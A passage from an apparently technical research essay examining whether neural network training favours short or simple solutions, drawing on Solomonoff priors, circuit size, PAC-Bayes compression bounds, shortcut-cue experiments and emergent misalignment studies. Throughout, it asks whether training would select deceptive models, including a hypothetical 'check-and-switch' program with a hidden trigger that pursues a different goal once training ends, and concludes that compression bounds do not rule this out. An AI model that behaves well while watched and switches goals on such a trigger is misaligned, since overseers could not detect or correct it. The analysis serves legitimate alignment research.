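Musat starts from an ordinary weight penalty, whereas Shaw and colleagues design a code for the weights that gives short programs short descriptions. Their proof uses a Transformer whose main weights act as an interpreter for a universal machine. A program z is stored in extra tokens placed before the input, and the network learns the numbers that represent those tokens. The prior assigns mass 2^-|z| to the setting that contains z and zero to any setting that contains no program. More layers let the program run longer, and more tokens give it more memory. As both increase, the shortest description of the data comes within a constant of the best one based on K.

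This shows that a prior over Transformer weights can be designed to match the Solomonoff prior, but the random weights that developers normally use don't follow such a prior. Shaw and colleagues note that making a Transformer imitate a universal machine step by step wastes its ability to do many calculations at once. They therefore recommend more flexible priors. They prove that one of these, based on clusters of weight values, has the same guarantee in a form that gradient descent can optimize.

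Still, the odd-or-even experiment showed that gradient descent can miss the short solution even when its objective includes the code length. Ordinary training doesn't include code length in its objective, so it should be even less likely to find a short solution.

### Residual networks and circuit size

For networks without loops, circuit size is a more natural measure. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) relates it to the weights of residual networks. These networks compute functions with real-valued outputs, so a binary circuit can only approximate them, and a closer approximation generally needs more gates.

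Jacot studies functions for which halving the error may take more than four times as many gates, where four is the factor for Monte Carlo methods, which average random samples. In this regime, the set of functions below a given level of difficulty is convex up to a constant factor, so an average of functions in the set is never much harder to compute than the functions themselves. This is surprising because finding the smallest circuit is normally a search through separate possibilities. No known algorithm does much better at that search than trying them all, while convex problems are often far easier to solve.

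The corresponding measure for a network considers how much each weight affects the output. A simplified version is

R = Σ |θᵢ| × (average sensitivity of the output to θᵢ).

A large weight that hardly affects the output adds little to R. By a rough argument, randomly removing all but about R²/ε² connections changes the output by only about ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, however large the original network. A small circuit can therefore approximate a network with a small R. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated measure, which also limits how far errors in one layer can spread through later ones.

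Jacot converts circuits to networks by replacing AND with the minimum of two numbers, OR with the maximum, and NOT with a change of sign. A residual network can compute each of these with a few neurons. Together, the conversions in both directions bound the network measure above and below by circuit size, but there is a gap between the bounds. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, if the smallest circuit for a given accuracy has 1,000 gates, minimising the network measure guarantees only a circuit of at most a million gates. Jacot suspects that this squaring happens only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular.

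The derived-goal program's circuit was only four times as large as the honest program's, well within this margin, so minimising Jacot's measure could select either program. The measure also penalises abrupt changes in the output, even when a small circuit can produce them. This could further disadvantage the check-and-switch program if its trigger changes the input only slightly.

Jacot argues that training residual networks amounts to a greedy search for small circuits, but the theorem doesn't prove this, because it applies to the smallest value of the measure over networks of any size. Jacot leaves for future work a proof that gradient descent gets close to that minimum. In addition, standard weight decay penalises the squares of the weights regardless of their effect on the output.

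### Does training approximate Solomonoff induction?

Lucius Bushnaq, an alignment researcher, has sketched a more ambitious connection. He treats a network roughly as a universal machine with limited computation, and its weight settings as programs. Simple functions leave more weights free, so they take up exponentially more of weight space. Fitting a large network to data by small local steps might then approximate Solomonoff induction with relatively little computation. Bushnaq calls this story oversimplified, and it has not been proved.

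One critic doubts that volume predicts what training finds. Conditioning a prior on the data takes every solution into account at once, while gradient descent only makes small changes to the solution it already has. Evolution also works by small changes, which may be why animals don't have wheels, even though wheels are simple. A more exact example is parity, where the answer is whether the sum of certain binary digits is odd or even. Given 30 examples with 20 digits each, a computer can easily find which digits matter by solving 30 linear equations in 20 unknowns, modulo 2, but a network can struggle to learn the same rule by gradient descent.

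The critic also doubts that random weights conditioned on the data would generalise well on realistic tasks. The success of SGD is weak evidence that they would if SGD is a very different learning method. Even if they did, the critic expects the connection to circuits to be more precise than any connection to programs, because a network is already much like a circuit, whereas a short program may need an enormous circuit.

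Bushnaq agrees that what training can find matters a great deal, but replies that small steps can still lead far from the starting point if a system also learns which problems to work on next, as people do when they learn to reason logically. Another participant in the discussion argued that training favours efficient solutions only among those close to what the network has already learned. On that view, the derived-goal program could occupy the largest share of weight space, yet training would not find it unless a series of small improvements led there.

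## How compression bounds on test error work

A compression bound holds for any network, however it was trained. If the network can be described in few bits compared with the number of training examples, its error on new examples from the same source is unlikely to be much higher than its training error.

### Deriving the simplest bound

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove their bound on test error in four steps. Test error here means the expected error rate on new examples from the same source as the training data.

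1. Before seeing the data, fix a code for networks whose codewords mark their own end. As in the Solomonoff prior, a network with an L-bit codeword gets weight 2^-L, and the weights add up to at most 1.
2. Consider one network, chosen without looking at the data, and n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that the network's test error exceeds its error on these examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²).
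3. Training chooses a network after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every network at once. Give each network its own margin t, wide enough that the chance of exceeding it is at most 2^-L × δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to 2^-L × δ gives t = √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].
4. The chance that any network at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ.

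So with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The proof requires only that the prior be fixed in advance, not that training follow it. If the prior could be chosen afterwards, one could wait for training to finish, give the resulting network a one-bit codeword, and wrongly conclude that any network generalises.

### How large the penalty is

Suppose a compressed network takes 100,000 bits, there are 1,280,000 training examples, and δ is 0.05. Then L ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 2,560,000 gives 0.0271, and the square root is about 0.165. If the compressed network gets 10% of the training examples wrong, its test error is at most 26.5%, with 95% confidence. Reducing δ to one in a million would barely change the bound, because it adds only about 11 to the sum of 69,318.

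The penalty is much larger if one counts the raw weights.

| What the code stores | Bits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed network | 100,000 | 0.165 |
| A million weights at 4 bits each | 4,000,000 | 1.04 |
| A million weights at 16 bits each | 16,000,000 | 2.08 |
| A million weights at 32 bits each | 32,000,000 | 2.94 |

No error rate can exceed 1, so the bounds in the last three rows guarantee nothing, even for a network that makes no mistakes in training. The penalty reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per training example. A bound is nonvacuous only if it is lower than the error rate guaranteed by guessing, so the network's description must use well under 2.9 bits per example.

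In the running example, suppose the planner and world knowledge that the programs share take 100,000 bits. The penalty is then 0.1647 for the stored-goal program and 0.1646 for the derived-goal program. The 180-bit difference between them, which is decisive under the Solomonoff prior, hardly changes the guarantee. The lookup table, at a billion bits, has a penalty of 16.5.

The square root is pessimistic for a network that makes no training errors. The reasoning behind the Guess & Check bound, that an inaccurate network is unlikely to get every example right, then gives

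test error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

which is 0.054 in the worked case instead of 0.165.

### Bounds for a distribution over networks

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the single network with a probability distribution Q over networks. Each prediction uses a fresh draw from Q. Researchers call Q the posterior, but it need not come from Bayes' rule, and the learner can choose it after seeing the data. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, give a version due to David McAllester. With probability at least 1 − δ,

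average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)].

P is the prior, and KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence, is the average of ln[Q(h)/P(h)] over networks h drawn from Q. If Q puts all its probability on one network with an L-bit codeword, KL(Q‖P) is L ln 2, and the bound nearly reduces to the simple one.

Spreading Q over several networks lowers the penalty. If 1,024 networks with 100,000-bit codewords all do equally well, Q can give them equal probability, and the relative entropy falls to the equivalent of 99,990 bits. The ten-bit reduction comes from not having to specify which of the 1,024 to use.

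With continuous weights, the same saving comes from basin volume. If Q is the prior restricted to some region of weight space, KL(Q‖P) is, up to a change of units, the length Scherlis and Belrose assign to that region. A network whose weights can change a lot without causing errors therefore has a smaller penalty.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

John Langford and Rich Caruana had applied this idea to networks with two hidden neurons. Dziugaite and Roy (2017) extended it to networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. The task was to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 55,000 training images. They first trained each network with SGD. They then gave every weight its own normal distribution and adjusted the means and variances by gradient descent to minimize the bound. They also centred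 the prior on the random starting weights instead of zero, so the penalty depended on how far the weights had moved from those values.

The resulting bounds on test error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, compared with an error of 50% for guessing. For one network with 471,000 weights, the relative entropy was about 7,400 bits, less than a kilobyte. Dziugaite and Roy used a version of the bound that is tighter when training error is low. It gave 16.1% for this network, while the square-root version would have given about 24%.

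The measured test error was much lower, at 3.2% to 3.5% for the randomised networks and 1.3% to 1.8% for the original ones. The guarantee covers only the randomised networks, which draw new weights for every prediction. When the researchers trained a network on random labels, the formula gave an error bound of 135%, which guarantees nothing.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used ordinary compression methods instead of optimising the bound. They removed most of the less useful weights, rounded the rest to a small set of shared values, and counted the bits needed to store the result. They then added as much random noise to the remaining weights as the network could tolerate, and subtracted from the count the bits of precision this made unnecessary.

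ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Compression reduced the network from 5.93 megabytes to 452 kilobytes, and the allowance for noise reduced its effective size to 350 kilobytes. This gave a bound of 96.5% on test error, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The pruned network's measured error was about 40%. For the weaker requirement that the right class be among the network's five best guesses, the bound was 89%.

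These bounds also depended on a tighter formula. With an effective size of 350 kilobytes, or about 2.9 million bits, the square-root formula would add 88 percentage points to the noisy network's 35% training error, giving a bound above 100%. Zhou and colleagues used a version by Olivier Catoni that never exceeds 100%. They estimated that for a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy, a bound close to the true error would need an effective size of about 30 kilobytes.

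In their 2022 paper, Lotfi and colleagues made networks compressible from the start of training. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is now a fixed random matrix rather than a prior, and w is a much shorter list of numbers. Training changes only w. A random seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the description needs little beyond w. They also learned which rounded values to use for w, and gave the most common values the shortest codes. On ten-class digit recognition, the best network took about 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues.

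The table gives bounds on test error. The last two columns use priors that are already informed by other training.

| Dataset | Guessing | 2018 method | 2022, random start | 2022, start from another dataset | 2022, prior fitted to part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 90% | 91.6% | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
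| Small photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | – | 40.9% |

The figures in the last column guarantee less about learning than the others, although they look the strongest. They come from training a network on part of the data, centring the prior on that trained network, and counting only the bits needed to describe later changes to it. Errors on the rest of the data then determine the bound. If the network hardly changes after the first stage, this is just an ordinary test on held-out data, and the bits learned in the first stage go uncounted. Lotfi and colleagues found that this nearly happened, and argue that bounds with a prior fixed before any training are more informative.

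*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that many measures of generalisation are fragile, raises a problem with the other bounds too. It reports that the size of the 2022 bounds comes mainly from mistakes that compression introduces on the training data, not from the relative entropy, which stayed almost flat as the training set grew. The bound for a network that made almost no training errors before compression can therefore mostly reflect how badly compression damaged it.

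### Language models, by document and by token

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its usual loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next token, measured in bits. The bound is difficult to apply to this loss because tokens in the same document are not independent, and because the loss has no upper limit, since a model can give the actual token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

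The 2023 paper by Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one example. To limit the loss, they mixed the model's predictions with a uniform guess:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V,

where V is the number of possible tokens and α is a small constant. With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, no token gets a probability below one in 500,000, so the loss is at most about 19 bits. The penalty in the simple bound is then multiplied by the range of the loss, here also about 19.

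The random subspace alone did not give enough compression, so they combined it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which writes the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this can replace 589,824 numbers with 6,144. They used this combination to train a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about nine billion tokens.

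The compressed model with 124 million weights had a bound of 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing, and a measured loss of 10.53. Compressed models with up to 849 million weights also had bounds of about 12 bits. An ordinary GPT-2 with 124 million weights had a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. The compressed model of that size often wrote ungrammatical text, so the guarantee applied to a much worse model than the one people would use.

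*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. The tokens do not have to be independent. Given the text so far, a model has some expected loss on the next token, and the actual loss may be higher or lower. The expected difference is zero at each token, so the differences tend to cancel out even though each token depends on the ones before it. Azuma's inequality limits how far their average is likely to stray from zero, and replaces Hoeffding's inequality in the proof.

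Because n was now in the billions, the models no longer needed such severe compression. The 2023 method gave a bound of 10.49 bits when applied to tokens, and a milder method gave 7.65. Rounding the weights of an ordinary pretrained GPT-2 worked about as well. The bounds for Meta's larger LLaMA2 models used versions rounded to two bits per weight and Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Rounded model | Weights | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Guessing (bits) | Bound on wrong top prediction |
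|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.3% |

The larger models have weaker guarantees because they take more bits to store. At two bits per weight, the 7-billion-weight model takes about 14 billion bits, which adds about 6 percentage points to the bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong. The 70-billion-weight model takes about 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 points.

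Lotfi and colleagues compared the 7.6-bit bound with bounds for simple models that use counts to predict each token from the few before it. The best of these bounds was 10.5 bits. Longer contexts made these bounds worse because the models had to store many more statistics.

The token bound is narrower than the document bound. It limits the average loss if one redrew each next token from the contexts already in the data. It doesn't cover new contexts, such as one indicating to a model that its training has ended. The 2024 paper argues that this average loss is still informative, because many contexts have several plausible continuations, and because an estimate of it closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.

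### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Developers often increase a model's size and its training data together, to get the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. The simple penalty then stops shrinking. For example, with 20 tokens per weight and four bits per weight, the model's size is 0.2 bits per token, so the penalty is about 0.26 times the range of the loss at any scale.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) derive a bound that does improve in this situation. It uses the variance of the loss as well as its range. In the standard inequality of this kind, if the loss has a range of 19 bits but a standard deviation of only three, the main penalty is about a third of what it would be in a bound that used only the range. Larger models have less variable losses, and rounding their weights does less damage, both of which tighten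 the bound. Finzi and colleagues say rounding does less damage because the rate at which a model absorbs new information grows more slowly than its capacity.

Other recent work bounds only what a model learns after its initial training. The 2023 paper had already shown that starting from pretrained weights instead of random ones lowered the bound on GPT-2's error from 72% to 35% when it learned to judge whether two questions meant the same thing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to training in which an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the correct one, determines the reward. It compresses the update to the weights and treats the pretrained model as given.

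Suppose such an update takes 5,000 bits, there are 50,000 independent problems, and the reward runs from 0 to 1. The simple formula then gives a penalty of about 0.19, however large the pretrained model is. The guarantee requires the pretrained model to be fixed independently of those problems, so it would not hold if the earlier training data included them. As with the image classifiers that started from another dataset, the bound does not limit what the model learned before the update.

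The bounds from these years can't all be ranked by tightness, because bits per token, error rates and average rewards are on different scales. Which models a bound covers matters as much as its size. The earlier image bounds apply to randomised or compressed networks, the 2024 language bounds to rounded ones, and the 2026 approach to a model with a small enough update. None of these bounds automatically applies to a network produced by ordinary training.

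With enough data, though, compression may be unnecessary. At 16 bits per weight, LLaMA2-7B takes about 112 billion bits, or less than 0.1 bits per token in Amber. The token formula would then add about 18 percentage points to the model's rate of wrong top predictions on that data. The rounded model's bound implies an error rate of roughly 41% on the same data, so if the original does no worse, its bound would be about 59%, which is looser than the rounded model's but still far better than guessing.

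For smaller datasets, one can bound the original network's test error by measuring how often it disagrees with the compressed network. Whenever the original is wrong, either the compressed network is wrong too or the two give different answers. The original's test error is therefore at most the compressed network's test error plus their rate of disagreement, which one can estimate on new, unlabeled inputs. If the compressed network has a bound of 12% and the two disagree on 3% of inputs, the original's test error is at most 15%, plus a small allowance for sampling error. If they disagree on half the inputs, the bound rises to about 62%, which is too loose to be of much use.

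## What compression bounds show about an Occam-style prior

A network with millions of weights can memorise images with random labels, yet the same network usually does well on new images when it is trained on correct labels. Some researchers think compression bounds explain why. On this view, training favours simple solutions, as Occam's razor recommends, and real data have simple patterns. If so, the bounds might also be evidence about whether training favours deceptive models.

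### Simple data and simple networks

David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem shows that all learning methods get 50% of unseen examples right when averaged over every possible way of labelling data with two classes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem does not rule out a general explanation of this kind, because nearly all those labellings are noise, whereas real data are highly compressible. For example, random labels for 60,000 images in ten classes take about 199,000 bits to write down. The smallest digit classifier Lotfi and colleagues made in 2022 took about 3,000 bits and got most of the real labels right. There are far too few 3,000-bit classifiers for one of them to match a typical set of random labels that well.

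Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks share this preference for simplicity, even on data they were not designed for. They turned each row of several data tables, on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks, which are designed for photographs, to classify the rows. Neighbouring pixels had no special relationship, so the convolutional design gave no obvious advantage. The networks still did well, and compression bounds nearly matched their measured test errors.

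Wilson (2025) argues more broadly in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that a model can safely be very flexible if it prefers simple solutions. One of his examples is a polynomial with powers up to x^150 and a penalty on the coefficients that doubles with each power. It describes a smooth curve reasonably well because it uses high powers only when the data require them, but it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Compression bounds suit such models because the penalty in the bound depends on the solution found, not on how many others the model could represent.

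### Three separate claims

The explanation combines three claims:

1. Training produces networks that can be compressed a great deal.
2. A network that fits its training data and can be compressed has a low test error.
3. Training selects networks because they are compressible.

Measurements of compressed size support the claim that trained networks are compressible, and the bounds turn those sizes into guarantees about test error. Neither shows why training produced compressible networks. Wilson points out that training need not use the prior behind the bound. If training favoured complex solutions, the bound would still hold but would be looser.

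Suppose two networks fit 1,280,000 examples equally well, and their shortest descriptions take 60,000 and 100,000 bits. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit makes the shorter one 2^40,000 times as likely. Training that always produced the longer one would violate this prior almost completely, but the bound would still guarantee that the longer network's test error was at most 16.5 percentage points above its training error. Training can miss solutions that are shorter by this much or more, as it did in Shaw and colleagues' odd-or-even task.

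Compressibility is still some evidence about inductive bias. Most functions that fit a training set have no short description, so a method that picked among them at random would hardly ever find a compressible one. Zhou and colleagues compressed an ordinary trained network to about a thirteenth of its size, which suggests that training has some bias correlated with compressibility. But priors based on kernels, circuit size or volume in weight space could also produce compressible networks. These priors can rank honest and deceptive models differently, so the compressibility of trained networks does not settle whether training favours honest or deceptive models.

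### How much can a loose bound explain?

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes even the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out test data. In *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) compared such bounds with held-out tests in fourteen published cases and found that the held-out test gave the better guarantee in thirteen.

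Those cases used priors fitted to part of the data, and so did Wilson's example of a surprisingly tight bound, an error of at most 16.6% when sorting small photographs into ten classes. With a prior fixed before any training, the corresponding bound is 58.2%, which rules out pure memorisation but leaves most of the network's accuracy unexplained.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply to tighter bounds. They prove that for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. So two different families of networks get the same best guarantee if they have equal fractions of networks at 1% training error, at 2%, and so on.

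A good guarantee therefore requires a prior that gives enough weight to networks that fit the data. One standard bound guarantees a 1.5% error from 60,000 examples, at 96.5% confidence, only if the prior gives networks with a training error of at most about 1.65% a total probability of at least 5 × 10^-12. By comparison, labelling each image with an independent random digit would achieve that training error with a probability below 10^-50,000. Even if the images were already sorted perfectly into 20 groups by digit, and each group were given a random label, the probability would be only about 2 × 10^-20. The theorem does not explain why a prior would favour good networks this strongly.

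Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that the 2022 compression prior does so without using the data, but they attribute this to the idea that compressible networks generalise rather than to PAC-Bayes theory. Their analysis supports an Occam-style prior as a good starting point for predicting real labels, but it doesn't show that SGD uses one.

### Networks that researchers compressed

Many of the bounds apply only to networks that researchers made compressible. Wilson replies that networks trained by adjusting only a short list of numbers often perform nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights do not depend on this method, though they still require rounding the weights. The performance of the restricted networks shows that good compressible solutions exist and that training can find them when there are few numbers to adjust. Ordinary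 training can adjust every weight and might lead to less compressible solutions.

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed how much the original network can matter. They trained five-layer networks to classify digits, updating the weights after every image. As the number of training images n grew, test error fell roughly as n^-0.43, but two bounds based on the sizes of the weights grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error would fall by about 63%, while the bounds would grow at least 4.8-fold.

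Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that uniform convergence, the technique of bounding the gap between training and test error for a whole set of networks at once, may be unable to explain why deep networks generalize. In several constructed examples, gradient descent learns a classifier with very low test error, but they prove that uniform convergence guarantees almost nothing about that error. This holds even if the set includes only low-test-error classifiers that gradient descent would produce. PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in these examples, because the learned boundary between classes is simple overall but has microscopic irregularities.

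This does not contradict the published compression bounds, which cover compressed or randomised networks. Nagarajan and Kolter also leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit penalties such as weight decay. But compression might remove the irregularities that made the original network's error hard to bound. Removing them hardly affects average error, but a deceptive response to a rare trigger could be the same kind of small irregularity. If compression removed that response, the compressed network's guarantee would not cover what the original does when the trigger appears.

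### No bound is tight for every dataset

Large comparisons have found that measures used to predict generalisation often fail. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers and reported surprising failures as well as promising results. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures and found that each had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in test error.

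*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when a model is flexible enough to fit many different labellings, no bound calculated only from the training set and the trained network can always be close to the true error. Suppose there are 1,000 images, each with one of two labels, and a network learns 500 of them perfectly. If coin tosses decided the other 500 labels, the network will get about 250 of them wrong, an error of 25% over all 1,000 images. If those labels happen to match the network's answers, the error is zero. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so the bound has the same value in both and must be at least 12.5 percentage points from the true error in one of them.

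Taking the training algorithm into account does not fully solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns certain kinds of function well, such as some sets of parities, no bound for it can be tight on every source of data. They acknowledge that a bound can still be tight in a particular case, and recommend that researchers state which data or algorithms they have in mind.

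This result is compatible with the Occam explanation. A compression bound heavily penalises any network with a long description, so it is loose when such a network is accurate. Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that real labels are usually simple suggests that this may not matter much in practice, but the simplicity of labels is an assumption about the data that does not follow from the bound.

### Adding a 200-bit conditional

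Adding a hidden trigger would hardly change the compression bound, just as the 180-bit difference between the stored-goal and derived-goal programs hardly changed it. For example, a 100,000-bit network trained on 1,280,000 examples might gain a 200-bit instruction to pursue a different goal if the input shows that training has ended. At 95% confidence, this would raise the penalty in the simple bound from 0.16455 to 0.16472, an increase of less than 0.02 percentage points. Raising the penalty by one percentage point would take about 12,500 extra bits.

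Each bound is only an upper limit, so a higher bound is also not evidence of a higher error. If the condition is never met on data from the training source, the two networks have the same test error on that data.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples. Even then, a model can behave badly on rare inputs. If none of the 1,280,000 training examples contained a certain trigger, one can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 2.3 of every million inputs from that source. A model that misbehaved whenever the trigger appeared would have barely any more average error. But if the model received 100 million inputs a day from the same source, the trigger could appear up to about 230 times a day.

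If people use the model on inputs from a different source, the guarantee still holds in a weaker form as long as no input becomes much more common. For example, if every input is at most ten times as common as before, the error rate is at most ten times as high, so a bound of 5% becomes 50%. But no such limit applies to an input that could not have occurred in training, such as the factors of RSA-2048 in Shavit's example or, possibly, a news report about events after training. A compression bound therefore does not rule out a model that starts to misbehave when it sees convincing evidence that training has ended.

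### What would show that training favours compressible networks?

Researchers could test directly whether training follows an Occam-style prior by finding solutions that fit the same data equally well but have different description lengths under a code chosen in advance. They would then train many networks and count how often each solution appeared. If training followed a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a solution ten bits longer than another should appear about a thousandth as often. The experiment would also have to vary description length separately from smoothness, circuit size and basin volume, since any of these could produce a similar preference.

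Goldblum and colleagues' tests of language models come closer to this than their bounds do. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity increased. Larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. However, GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, where simple sequences may be common.

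Before any training, GPT-2 models with random weights were also exponentially more likely to generate simple sequences than complex ones. The sequences were binary and ten symbols long, and the complexity of each was the length of the shortest block that repeats to make it. This result is evidence about the initialization prior, and it supports the claim about training only if the preference survives among networks that fit the training data.

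Wilson also offers an explanation, separate from the bounds, for why training finds compressible networks. He suggests that flat solutions, which are usually easier to compress, take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow. But he calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards compressible solutions.

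## Which of two equally fitting solutions trained networks pick

Researchers can test inductive bias directly by training a network on data that several rules fit equally well, then giving it inputs on which the rules disagree. Swapping the colours of the two shapes is one such test.

### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) ran a version with four cues. Each training image showed a simple figure on a black background, and any one of the figure's colour, scale, shape or orientation was enough to predict the label. For example, every image with label 1 might show a small red square, and every image with label 2 a medium-sized green ellipse. The test images combined the cues freely, so a network that used shape would give a small green square label 1, while one that used colour would give it label 2.

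They graded the test answers once for each cue. With three labels, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when graded by colour and about 33% when graded by any other cue. They trained three kinds of network from ten random initializations, and all three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the vision transformer ignored the other cues, while the convolutional network also picked up a little scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was not a cue, scale became the dominant one.

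In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger explains the colour result by saying that the colour rule is simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement. But if the only evidence that colour is simpler is that networks choose it, the explanation is circular and could not predict whether training would choose a deceptive model. Scimeca and colleagues avoided this by measuring complexity separately. They trained convolutional networks of different widths on one cue at a time and recorded the smallest that got fewer than 1% of the training labels wrong. They also measured the size of basins by how far they could move a network's weights before retraining on the ambiguous data made it switch to another cue.

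| Cue | Weights in the smallest network | Rank by preference | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The ranking by network size matches the order of preference exactly. But the measurement uses gradient descent, so a cue might need a large network because it is hard to learn, even if a small network could represent it.

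Almost any of the priors would have predicted that the networks would pick colour. A program can identify the colour by adding up the red, green and blue in the image and comparing the totals. This takes a short program, few steps and relatively few gates, and a kernel learns it easily because the totals change gradually with the pixels. The experiment therefore supports a bias towards simple rules, but it does not show which measure of simplicity matters.

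### Narrow and general harmful behaviour

Fine-tuning can pose a similar choice. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then produced the effect with other data, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and showed that a very small addition to the weights was enough. A model trained on the financial data could fit it either by learning to give harmful advice only about money or by learning to give harmful answers in general.

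*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. A natural measure of efficiency is the norm, or overall size, of the weight change needed for a given fit. If the narrow solution needed a change twice as large, a penalty on squared weights would be four times as large. Stability is how well the fit survives small disturbances to the weights, so a more stable solution should also have a larger basin.

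Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on the financial data with several learning-rate schedules. They found no run that fit the data at least as well and behaved substantially better on other questions. This is weak evidence that no such solution exists, because the schedules may all have led to the same region of weight space.

A prior on program length would predict the general solution, because restricting the harmful answers to financial questions takes extra bits. A prior on circuit size would probably predict it too, since the narrow solution needs extra gates to recognise the topic. A kernel instead predicts that harmful behaviour spreads most to questions that resemble the training examples.

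Some evidence fits the kernel's prediction better. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) compared 12 open models fine-tuned on insecure code with copies fine-tuned on secure code. Only two became more broadly misaligned with both random seeds, and three more with one seed. Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test questions about harm and safety, had this effect on all 12. Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test question's internal representation overlapped with those of the training questions, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. The relevant kernel would be the pretrained model's.

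The order of learning matters too. When insecure code caused broad misalignment, the misalignment appeared after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. In five of seven cases, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early and keep at least 90% of the task performance without broad misalignment. A prior over finished solutions does not explain why the narrow behaviour usually came first. But with the medical data, broad misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping training before it appeared always lost more than 10% of the task performance.

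Both the narrow and the general solution give harmful answers openly during training, because the training data contain them, so neither is deceptive in the sense used here. But the narrow solution resembles the check-and-switch program in structure, since both need a test that decides which of two behaviours to use. If training tends to avoid such tests, that is some evidence against the check-and-switch program, but not against the derived-goal program, which has no such separate test.

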